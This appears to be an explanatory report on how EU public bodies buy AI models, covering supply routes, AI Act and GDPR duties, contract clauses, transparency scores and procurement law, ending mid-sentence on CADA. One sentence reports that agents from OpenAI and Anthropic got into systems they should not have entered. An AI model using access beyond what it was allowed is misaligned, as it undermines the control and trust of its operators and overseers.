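# Digital sovereignty and European values in the public procurement of AI models in the EU

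## What a public body chooses when it buys an AI model

Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to make decisions about, and keep running, the digital systems and data it depends on. In the European Union, the idea now affects public procurement, the rules under which ministries, hospitals, municipalities and other public bodies (in legal terms, contracting authorities) buy goods and services. When these bodies buy artificial intelligence (AI), EU institutions want them to consider not only price and performance but also how transparent the AI is, where the data goes, and which government has power over the supplier. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, proposed on 3 June, would make part of this a legal duty. It is not yet law. In early November the member states and the European Parliament were still working out their positions, as the journalist Ströbele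 Romero reported in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026).

An AI model is the trained component at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. An AI system is the whole product that people use, including its screens, logins and links to other software. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer has not published the training data and code.

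### One purchase, four supply routes

A regional health authority, for example, may want an assistant to summarise case files and draft letters. Whenever staff use it, text from a patient's file goes as a prompt to a model, which returns a summary or a letter. The authority can obtain this assistant in four ways. Route A is a closed US model used through the developer's own service, such as OpenAI's. Route B is a closed US model that a hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies, above all Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hosts in an EU data centre. Route C is a European company's model, such as one from the French firm Mistral AI, on a European cloud. Route D is an open-weight model that the authority downloads and runs on its own servers.

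| Route | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can change or stop the service | What the authority can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer's own service | The US developer | The developer, within its retention terms | The developer | Outputs, documentation, contract terms |
| B: hyperscaler in the EU | The developer and the hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler, and the developer through its agreement with it | Outputs, documentation, some logging settings |
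| C: European model and cloud | The European developer, and the cloud company if it hosts the model | Whichever of them runs the service | Either of them | Outputs, documentation, and whatever more the contract grants |
| D: own servers | The authority, which has its own copy | The authority | The authority | The weights, all its own logs, and anything else the developer has published |

The cells for route A leave out many conditions. OpenAI does not train its models on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. But by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can contain prompts and responses, in this case parts of patients' files. Customers may ask for zero data retention, but OpenAI has to approve the request. It can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers, on written notice, where it needs to investigate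 or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

OpenAI lets European customers have their content stored and processed in the region once it has approved them for one of its retention controls. It charges 10% more for this on eligible models released since 5 March 2026. Eligible buyers of ChatGPT for Healthcare have a similar option, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Account details, metadata and usage statistics may still leave the region. European residency is not available with the fastest processing mode for GPT-6 Astra. A developer can also discontinue a product, as OpenAI did with its video-generation interface on 24 September 2026.

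On route B, the developer does not handle the buyer's everyday use of the model. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside its own cloud, Azure, and prompts do not reach OpenAI. The buyer's choice of deployment determines where prompts are processed. With a "DataZone" deployment set up in an EU country, Microsoft may process them in any EU country. With a "Global" deployment, it may process them anywhere it runs the model, although stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. If Microsoft's monitoring finds signs of abuse, it may take a sample of prompts for review, first by automated means and then, if necessary, by employees who work in the European Economic Area. It may also throttle or suspend an account where it detects abuse. Customers whom Microsoft has approved for modified monitoring can check in their own account that the storage of prompts for abuse review is off. This is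 one of the few things on route B that a buyer can confirm for itself.

The Commission acknowledges in its proposal that cloud companies have launched versions of their services tailored to European customers worried about sovereignty. It argues that these versions do not solve the main problems, because foreign laws can still apply to the provider and the service can still degrade or stop. Whether the Commission is right depends on what US law can compel and how likely a cut-off is, and knowing where the servers are does not settle either question.

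On route C, every company in the contract can be subject to EU courts and regulators. That advantage is real but limited to jurisdiction, since a European developer may still keep its weights as closed as an American one does, retire a model the authority relies on, or sell itself to a foreign company. The authority also has to check what a European supplier's service depends on, because some European cloud companies work as partners of the big US clouds, as Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) notes.

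Route D gives the authority the most control and the most work. Nobody can remove the weights from its servers, and the model stays the same until the authority replaces it. The authority must buy, maintain and secure the hardware, and find staff who can run it. Open weights also add less transparency than the word "open" suggests. In its communication on European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy (2026), the Commission argues that public source code allows independent inspection and audit. That argument does not carry over to weights, because an engineer can read a program line by line but cannot tell by inspecting billions of numbers how a model will summarise a difficult case file. The authority can still test a fixed version as often and as harshly as it likes, knowing that nobody has altered it between tests.

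### The layers beneath the model

Each route arranges the same stack differently. The top layer is the application, the assistant that staff use, which sends requests to the model. The model runs either on servers that the authority owns or on a cloud, meaning computing power and storage that a provider rents out on demand. The machines stand in a data centre, which supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. The bottom layer consists of AI chips, specialised processors that carry out the model's arithmetic.

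Controlling one layer does not give a public body control of the next. The authority might hire a software company from its own city to build the assistant, and that company might send every prompt to a US model. On route B, the data centre is in the EU, but the cloud company and the model developer are American. On route C, the top four layers can all be European, but the chips will almost certainly not be. The EU produces only around 10% of the world's semiconductors and, according to the European Commission, depends excessively on the United States and East Asia for some types of chip, including AI chips. The chips on route D will almost certainly come from outside the EU too.

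These dependencies differ in how quickly they cause disruption. If a supplier shuts off a hosted model, the health authority loses its assistant that day, whereas a halt in chip sales leaves it with working machines that it cannot easily expand or replace. For a buyer concerned mainly with continuity, the cloud and model layers therefore deserve more attention than the chips, even though Europe is very weak in chips too.

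CADA as proposed also separates these layers. Its definition of a "cloud computing service" would include remote access to an AI system, but not the system itself or its underlying model. The sovereignty grades that CADA would give to cloud services would therefore apply to the hosting of the health authority's assistant but not to its model. According to the political consultancy DeHavilland, the dispute over the Commission's plans is about which layers need European control and which Europe can safely leave to allied supply chains.

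The European Commission gives market shares for only one of the five layers, the cloud. It reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70%. The figures come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. According to its analysts, the share fell because European providers' local revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, had 2% each.

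Synergy measures revenue from cloud infrastructure, and its "Europe" includes the United Kingdom, one of its two largest national markets, although the Commission presents the result as the share of EU providers. Ströbele Romero reports that a study for the European Parliament puts the European share at 13%. *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an earlier figure of over 90% for US firms, which is inconsistent with Synergy's 15% for Europeans. The order of magnitude is still reliable, but none of these figures measures whose AI models public bodies use.

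### Two separate concerns: values and sovereignty

EU documents often mention "European values" and "digital sovereignty" in the same sentence, but it helps a buyer to consider them separately. European values concern transparency, fundamental rights and human oversight. The health authority would ask whether patients know that a machine drafted their letter, whether the summaries are worse for some groups of patients than for others, and whether a clinician checks the text before anyone acts on it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, deals with these matters. Digital sovereignty concerns data, jurisdiction and continuity. Here the authority would ask who can obtain the case files, under whose law, and whether the assistant will still work next year if relations with the supplier's government worsen. The European Commission writes in its explanatory memorandum to CADA that the AI Act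 "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

A purchase can support European values but not digital sovereignty, or the reverse. A US developer on route A might document its model thoroughly and test it for bias, but still be subject to US courts. With an open-weight model on route D, an authority might keep every case file in its own building even though the developer has published nothing about the training data. Human oversight hardly depends on the route, since the authority decides whether a clinician reads each letter. Protecting personal data matters to both, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the Commission argues that less dependence on providers from third countries (countries outside the EU) would improve it.

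Sovereignty has no settled meaning, and the competing definitions would lead the health authority to different choices. In the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* of November 2025, the member states describe it as the ability "to freely choose their own solutions" while still benefiting from global partners. An authority that compared all four routes, picked route A and kept a workable way to switch could claim to have met that standard. The Commission's wording of June 2026 is more demanding. It refers to Europe's ability "to develop, control and scale" critical technologies, which points towards purchases that build up European suppliers, even where the buyer would otherwise choose differently. Both texts reject isolation and protectionism.

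Researchers at the Joint Research Centre acknowledged in 2025 that digital sovereignty still lacked a clear, shared definition. In *Navigating opportunities, trade-offs and open questions* (July 2026), Bryson, Danneels and colleagues found that its practical implications for public administrations were still not well enough understood. Public buyers are therefore pursuing a goal for which the EU's own experts have not yet produced practical instructions.

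### Where the agenda came from

The two strands, digital sovereignty and European values, began together in the *Berlin Declaration on Digital Society and Value-Based Digital Government*, which the responsible ministers of all member states signed on 8 December 2020 during the German Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The declaration described digital sovereignty as the ability of citizens and public administrations to decide and act for themselves in the digital world. To support this, the ministers favoured common standards, open-source software and the freedom to swap out parts of an IT system. The declaration also called for transparent and explainable AI in the public sector, with human oversight where necessary. The ministers undertook to strive, by 2024, to build fundamental rights into their rules for buying technology. They also asked the Commission to propose a law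 on AI, a request that led towards the AI Act.

By 2024 the emphasis had moved to economics and power. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that September. The Commission cites it for the estimate that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Draghi urged the EU to keep a foothold in areas where it needs sovereignty, such as security and encryption, and to regain control over data and cloud services.

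All EU member states adopted the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the EU, 2025), initiated by Austria, before a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. It links digital sovereignty to European values less closely than the Berlin Declaration of 2020 did. The 2025 declaration refers to democratic values and supports targeted use of public procurement to raise demand for EU suppliers, but *EU's Digital Sovereignty and the Rights-Based Imperative* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) criticises it for not explicitly recognising fundamental rights.

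The Technological Sovereignty Package followed on 3 June 2026, comprising CADA, a second Chips Act, an open-source strategy and a roadmap for AI in the energy sector. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), President Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe could not risk depending on others for "the technologies that keep our hospitals running".

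She has since narrowed her view of which technologies Europe must build itself. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, she said that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology, meaning the most capable models available, to get the most value from it. She emphasised applying AI in industry and society, while maintaining that Europe needs its own computing capacity. In 2025 the Commission had announced AI gigafactories, very large computing centres, as places to develop frontier models, and its tender for them was still open when Ströbele Romero described the change of course in November. If the new course holds, the most capable models available to the health authority will probably still come from outside the EU, and European control will have to come from the layers around them.

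## What EU law already requires of an AI model in public use

Whichever of the four routes the health authority takes, EU law already places duties on both the company behind the model and the authority. The AI Act applies regardless of nationality, so a developer in San Francisco that offers its model in the EU must provide the same documents as one in Paris. Duties under the Act depend on role. A provider develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market, or into use, under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional work. The health authority will normally be a deployer, although some choices make it a provider.

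### What the developer must document, and for whom

The AI Act classes large language models, such as one used to summarise case files, as general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Their developers have had documentation duties since 2 August 2025, but have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the 2025 date. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current wording of these duties.

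Regulators are entitled to the most information about a model. A provider must keep a technical file and give it to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, on request. The file's minimum contents, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the provider designed the model to optimise for, how it obtained and selected its data, how it checked the data for bias, and how much computing power and energy it used.

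Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter file. According to the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, it covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and licence, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The file must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. It need not explain the design choices or how the developer checked for bias, and the developer may protect its trade secrets.

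Developers must publish a summary of the content used to train their models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025, sets the mandatory form. Developers name the large public data sets they used and describe in general terms the data they licensed, collected from users or generated with other models. For text scraped from the web, they list the most heavily used domain names but not the individual pages. Every developer must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

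Article 53 does not entitle a health authority that buys a finished assistant to see the shorter file, although the software company that built the assistant can obtain it. If the authority's own engineers connect the model to its systems and run the result under the authority's name, the authority becomes the provider of an AI system and can ask the model's developer for the file directly. Other buyers have to ask for it in the contract.

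Developers of open-source models do not have to produce either file, the one for regulators or the one for companies building on the model. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An authority on route D could therefore be legally entitled to less information about a mid-sized model on its own servers than a software company would be about a closed model it builds on. The developer may well publish more than the Act requires, but the authority cannot count on that.

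The AI Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The exemption excludes systems that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules, so it is of little help to a public body in sensitive uses. Adapting a model carries less legal risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that further training makes an organisation the provider of a new model only if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A health authority that tunes an open model on its own letters will stay far below that threshold.

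### The Code of Practice and the new enforcement powers

Article 53 leaves open how detailed the files must be. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary code that addresses this, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form. Signatories also commit to answering requests for further information from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days, a deadline the Act does not set.

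The Commission's list names 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German firm Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories in August 2025, so the number has not grown since launch. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. All three have released widely used open-weight models, which an authority on route D might download.

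A bidder's signature on the Code of Practice is weaker evidence of compliance than it may look, because only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption that a provider complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Developers that have not signed the Code can comply by other adequate means. A tender that gives points for signing therefore rewards a commitment, and it may penalise a company that documents its model just as well without signing.

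Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), to more than thirty providers (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). Some concerned safety, after a summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had got into systems they should not have entered. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and the Commission aimed these particularly at companies that had not talked to the AI Office or had not published a training summary. A year after the duty to publish that summary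 began, buyers therefore could not assume that every model on the market had one, even though it is the one document meant for the general public.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews still described the incidents as the first test of the rules (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). For the health authority, this power is also a risk, because a regulator in Brussels, as well as a government or supplier abroad, could take a model out of service.

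### When a use becomes high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what a system is used for. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, covers public authorities judging whether people are eligible for essential services such as healthcare, but not summarising files or drafting letters. An authority can easily cross into high-risk use. If staff start asking the assistant which applicants qualify for home care, the authority itself becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because the supplier never intended that use. It then takes on a manufacturer's obligations, such as risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system conforms to the Act.

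The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened the authority's position. The original supplier must now give the authority, as the new provider, sufficient documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. The supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to become a high-risk one, which it can do in one sentence of its terms of use.

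Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system, including its developer, must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaches. Open-source tools and components are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work on route D, where the authority may have downloaded the weights without dealing with the developer.

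If the authority buys a system that its supplier already sells as high-risk, the authority has a deployer's duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. It must:

- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the supplier and the regulator if it appears to present a risk
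- keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- use only a system that is in the EU's public database, and register its own use there
- inform staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work
- tell people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

The phrase about control of the logs matters to the choice of route because the authority holds all the logs only on route D.

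Public bodies must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most Annex III systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the authority describes where, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system will probably affect, and what specific harms they risk. It also describes the human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain, and sends the results to the national regulator. It may build on an earlier assessment of a similar case, but must update the assessment when the facts change. The authority has to rely on information from the provider to identify the harms, so the assessment will not show how a model treats patients who write in a second language if the provider does not know.

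None of these duties on deployers binds the health authority yet. The Omnibus postponed them because standards and national regulators were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules for AI systems |
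| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

The last line matters most to a buyer today. A high-risk system intended for public authorities that reaches the market before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. A three-year contract signed now could therefore end before the high-risk duties apply.

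The transparency rules in force since August 2026 cover chatbots that people talk to directly and some published text, but not a letter that a member of staff has checked and sent to one patient. The AI Act therefore does not require the authority to tell the patient that an AI model drafted the letter. Patients may expect to be told, and this is one of the first things that someone concerned with European values might ask for.

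### Before a patient's file goes into a prompt

Data protection law already applies in full, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), submitting a prompt that contains a patient's name or history counts as processing personal data, and the authority must meet the regulation's requirements before anyone submits one.

Processing personal data needs a legal basis. For a public body, this is usually a task assigned by law, because public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests", the flexible ground that companies often use, when performing their tasks. Health data need a further justification, such as providing care under a duty of professional secrecy. Using a model for a letter about a patient's own treatment should fit within these grounds. Using thousands of old files to train the model further is a different purpose and would need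 its own justification.

The authority also needs a contract with anyone who processes the data on its behalf. The contract must require the processor to act only on the authority's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, obtain authorisation for subcontractors, delete or return the data at the end, and submit to audits. Closed services fit these terms imperfectly, because a supplier such as OpenAI may read flagged prompts for its own safety purposes. Before signing, the authority should settle with its data protection officer whether a supplier that does this is still following the authority's instructions. Route D involves no processor as long as the authority runs the servers itself.

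The third requirement is a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR makes compulsory for large-scale processing of health data. The authority must complete it before processing starts, and must consult the national data protection regulator if a high risk remains that it cannot reduce. Since the Omnibus, the authority can refer to this assessment, or copy from it, in its fundamental rights assessment. One cannot replace the other, because a model that keeps every file secure could pass a data protection assessment while writing shorter, vaguer summaries for older patients.

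Under a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, organisations that deploy a model should also carry out an appropriate check that its developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully. The public training summary is of limited help, because a list of web domains does not show whose data the developer collected or on what legal ground. The GDPR also restricts transfers of data outside the EU, which raises the separate issue of foreign access. A broader omnibus on data and privacy law could change some of these rules, but it was still going through a separate legislative process in July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026).

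### What a contract can add

Much depends on the contract, because the high-risk duties start so late and Article 53 creates no duties towards the buyer of the finished product. In March 2025, the Community of Practice on Public Procurement of AI, a network of public buyers supported by the Commission, published revised EU model contractual clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as payment, liability and applicable law to the main contract.

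The supplier of the assistant signs the clauses, and it is often not the developer of the model. It may have no more influence over OpenAI or Google than the authority does, and it can only promise what it can obtain from the developer. A supplier that relies on a closed model can meet some clauses more fully than others.

**Documentation.** The supplier hands over technical documentation and instructions for use, detailed enough for the authority or an outside expert to judge whether the system meets the requirements. A supplier can do this for its own software and can ask the developer for permission to pass on the Annex XII file. The supplier will probably refuse to promise the design history, which the developer has to give only to regulators. A buyer would do better to list the Annex XII items by name than to demand "full documentation", which a supplier might answer with marketing material.

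**Audit.** The supplier cooperates with inspections by the authority or someone acting for it. Large providers tend to offer certificates and summaries of audits they commissioned themselves. The authority is in a strong position on personal data, because the GDPR obliges a processor to allow audits, including inspections. That right covers how the processor handles the prompts, but not the developer's training runs, where a closed provider has most to protect and is most likely to refuse an audit.

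The authority keeps all rights to its own data, and the supplier may use that data only to perform the contract. Providers can accept this fairly easily, because major business services already exclude customers' data from training by default. The clauses also cover data sets belonging to the supplier and to third parties, and the handover of data sets. A developer of a closed model is unlikely to hand over its training data for the price of a regional contract, and it may not have the right to.

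The explanation clause requires the supplier to help the authority explain to an affected person how the system reached a result, including the key factors and what change in the input would have led to a different one. Once the high-risk duties apply, people will also be able to demand that the authority clearly explain the part AI played in a decision with serious effects on them. A supplier can honestly sign the clause for a simple scoring formula, but not for a language model. A language model can give a convincing but false account of how it reached an answer, and nobody can yet determine the true reasons from the weights, open or closed. The authority can test the effect of a change in input itself by running the same file many times with one fact altered. This works on every route, provided that the model's version does not change between runs. For real decisions, it is safer for an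 official to decide and write down the reasons.

### Whether transparency can decide between models

Suppose the health authority has three candidates that all write acceptable letters: a closed model whose developer has signed the Code, an open-weight model, and a fully documented one. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, fully documents its Olmo models by publishing their training data and code as well as their weights.

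| What the authority can learn | Closed model, Code signed | Open-weight model | Fully documented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and architecture | Through the company building on it, within trade-secret limits | Directly | Directly, with the reasons for them |
| Training data | Public summary; type and origin through the building company | Public summary, unless the developer offers more | The data themselves, or the means to rebuild them |
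| Behaviour on its own files | By testing, while the version lasts | By testing a fixed version | By testing a fixed version, after checking whether the test texts were in the training data |
| The reasons for one answer | Not reliably | Not reliably | Not reliably |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and other institutions, is the most systematic measurement of what developers disclose. It scores each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering its data, computing power, capabilities, risks and use after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average across 13 companies was about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

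IBM scored highest for transparency, with 95 points. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral AI, the only EU company in the group, scored 18, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. A public buyer therefore cannot assume that a developer is transparent because it is European or publishes its models' weights. IBM, DeepSeek and Alibaba all publish weights, but IBM scored more than 60 points higher than the other two.

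There are reasons to be cautious about ranking bids by their transparency scores, even though these range from 14 to 95. The index covers what companies disclosed before the Commission could enforce anything, and a developer may tell a paying customer more than it tells the public. Many of the indicators, such as the energy used to train a model, also have little to do with the health authority's decision. Most importantly, the scores don't predict whether a model will leave out an allergy when it summarises a difficult file. The authority would learn far more about that by testing the model on a few hundred of its own anonymised cases, with clinicians marking the errors, than by reading any developer's documentation.

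Documents help an authority answer some questions that tests cannot, such as whether the developer had lawful grounds for using its training data, whether a good test result comes from skill or from the model having been trained on the test, and whether the developer permits the intended use. Because these are mostly yes-or-no questions, the authority could make a few documents minimum conditions, such as the Annex XII file, a published training summary and terms that allow the intended use, and then compare the bidders who meet them by performance on its own cases. It could reserve extra points for documentation that someone on its staff will read, such as test results in the languages its patients speak.

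## How far a public buyer may prefer a European supplier

A health authority that wants a European supplier would use minimum conditions and extra points, as it does to reward good documentation. Current procurement law limits both. The authority may ask for almost anything that makes the assistant safer or more useful for its purpose, but it may not normally favour a bidder for being European. Two Commission proposals from 2026, CADA and a general Public Procurement Act, would change that in different ways.

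### Where a sovereignty requirement fits in a tender

Directive 2014/24/EU governs most public purchases through the national laws that implement it. It applies to service contracts worth at least €216,000 for regional bodies or €140,000 for central government. Authorities must treat all bidders equally and may not design a purchase to favour particular companies.

The authority first describes what it wants to buy in technical specifications. It then excludes bidders with, for example, a corruption conviction, and applies selection criteria on professional standing, finances and technical ability. It scores the remaining bids against award criteria whose weights it has published in advance. These criteria must be linked to the subject matter of the contract, so they must concern the product or service at some stage of its life and not the bidder's general business conduct. The winner must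 then comply with the contract conditions.

| Step | A requirement that should be lawful | A requirement that probably is not |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specifications | Prompts and logs stay in the EU; the model can run on the authority's own servers | The model must come from an EU developer |
| Selection criteria | Experience of running AI systems in hospitals | Majority European ownership |
| Award criteria | Points for a tested plan to switch suppliers, or for a longer guarantee that the model version will not change | Points for the bidder's nationality |
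| Contract conditions | Notice before the supplier changes the model or a subcontractor | A promise to invest in European technology elsewhere |

The directive bans specifications that refer to a particular origin in a way that favours or eliminates certain companies, except in rare cases where the buyer cannot otherwise describe what it needs. It also limits selection to the three kinds of criteria above, which do not include ownership. A buyer therefore has to describe the protection it wants and let any supplier show that it can provide it. Some requirements will exclude most US services in practice, such as a requirement that no company subject to foreign disclosure orders can read the prompts. The more a requirement narrows the field, the better the authority must be able to justify it, which is easier for psychiatric case files than for a newsletter.

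A requirement on one layer can also influence another. Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) proposes using purchases of software and platforms to steer demand towards cloud providers that meet sovereignty criteria. The health authority could do this by specifying where and how the supplier must host the assistant.

According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Single Market*, public bodies have tended to avoid criteria that favour European products because they fear legal challenges. Other leading economies oblige their public buyers to prefer domestic suppliers wherever international agreements allow it, according to the *Innovation procurement uptake report* (2025), but EU procurement rules contain no such preference.

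### Purchases in which nobody compares models

The discussion above covers an authority that holds its own tender for an AI assistant, but an authority may not need to. Under a framework agreement, a central purchasing body, which buys on behalf of many public bodies, runs one competition and fixes the terms for up to four years. Individual authorities then place orders, sometimes without any further competition. If the framework covers "office software and related cloud services", whoever assembled the catalogue has largely decided which models authorities can order.

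Resellers have a similar effect. An authority that already uses Microsoft's products may ask resellers to compete to supply its licences. The resellers compete on margin and service, but every bid offers the same product, including any AI model inside it. The winner may well be a local company, and the contract would then appear in procurement statistics as one with a European supplier.

An authority can also add an assistant to an existing contract. The directive allows small changes without a new tender, up to 10% of the original value for services, if the addition stays below the directive's thresholds and does not change the nature of the contract. The Commission's Public Procurement Act would treat changes of up to 15% as insubstantial, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. That would make it easier to switch on an AI feature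 in a large existing software contract without comparing the model with others.

CADA would make central buying more common by letting the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems for national authorities. The Commission could conclude framework contracts or act as a wholesaler, buying services and reselling them. At least two member states would first have to sign an agreement with the Commission, but an authority could join even if its own government had not signed. An authority that ordered through the Commission would count as having met its procurement obligations.

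Joint procurement through the Commission could help a health authority that has no one able to assess AI models. It would also move the choice of model to Brussels, where a steering committee of the Commission and the participating states would set the direction. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the law firm Eubelius doubts whether the Commission can write one specification that suits a wide range of projects.

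### Which foreign suppliers have a right to equal treatment

A bidder from outside the EU has a right to equal treatment if an international agreement grants it. The most important such agreement is the Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA) of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its parties, which include the EU, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom but not China, must treat each other's suppliers no less favourably than their own in purchases the agreement covers.

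The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on bidders from countries without such an agreement in two cases. In *Kolin*, decided on 22 October 2024, a Turkish construction company challenged the award of a Croatian railway contract. The Court held that companies from countries without guaranteed access cannot claim equal treatment under EU procurement directives. Only the EU can make general rules about their access, and until it does, each contracting authority decides whether to admit them. *Qingdao*, decided on 13 March 2025, concerned a consortium led by a Chinese train manufacturer, which a Romanian authority had excluded under a new national law. The Court confirmed that the consortium had no right to equal treatment, but held that Romania could not make such a law itself.

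The Commission staff note *Participation in the EU procurement market of bidders from non-covered third countries* explains that an authority that has not announced a policy on these bidders may accept or reject their bids at any point in the procedure. The bidders cannot rely on the principles of transparency and proportionality in EU procurement law. In *Bordering the irresponsible*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises the Commission for making basic legal principles depend on where a bidder comes from. Buyers have a practical reason to be more transparent than the note requires, because foreign companies will not spend money on a bid that the authority may reject without warning.

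**Chinese suppliers.** If Alibaba itself bid to supply the assistant, the health authority could turn it away. But a Chinese model is more likely to arrive as free, downloadable weights inside a European software company's product. The bidder is then European and has full rights, so the authority cannot rely on *Kolin* to exclude the model. It has to do so through its specifications, for reasons such as missing documentation or poor results in security tests.

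US companies are in a much stronger position because the WTO's Government Procurement Agreement (GPA) covers many of the EU's purchases, and because they usually sell through subsidiaries in the EU, which count as EU companies. The GPA's protection has gaps, since each party lists the buyers, services and contract values it opens to the others. The EU opens a service to another party's suppliers only as far as that party has opened the same service, and the United States leaves several kinds of data-processing and timesharing services off its list. Lawyers could therefore argue that the agreement does not cover some US cloud services, but rejecting a bid on that basis would be risky, especially if the bid came from an Irish subsidiary.

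### The public-order exception

CADA would exclude some suppliers whom the GPA protects, because it would require authorities to buy only cloud services that meet a set sovereignty grade. The European Commission justifies this under Article III:2(a) of the GPA, which lets a party take measures "necessary to protect public morals, order or safety" if it does not use them for arbitrary discrimination or as a disguised restriction on trade. The Commission names critical dependencies, unauthorised access to data, sabotage and espionage as threats to public order.

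The exception is easiest to defend where a disruption or leak would do serious public harm, as with police records or a hospital's emergency systems. Similarly, CADA's higher grades would apply only to activities that a member state's risk assessment has identified as important to public order.

The argument has two weaknesses. The Commission counts dependence itself as a threat, although relying on a foreign supplier is normal in trade and harms public order only if someone exploits it. It also presents CADA partly as industrial policy, with "concrete opportunities for smaller EU-based providers" among its aims. A government that challenged the law would quote such passages as evidence of a disguised restriction. It would also argue that the exclusion is unnecessary because measures such as encryption could protect the data.

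### Points for contributing to a European ecosystem

Article 32 of CADA uses a milder instrument. When authorities buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to score bids on what the bidder contributes to a European cloud and AI ecosystem, which the proposal calls "Union added value". The authority would assess:

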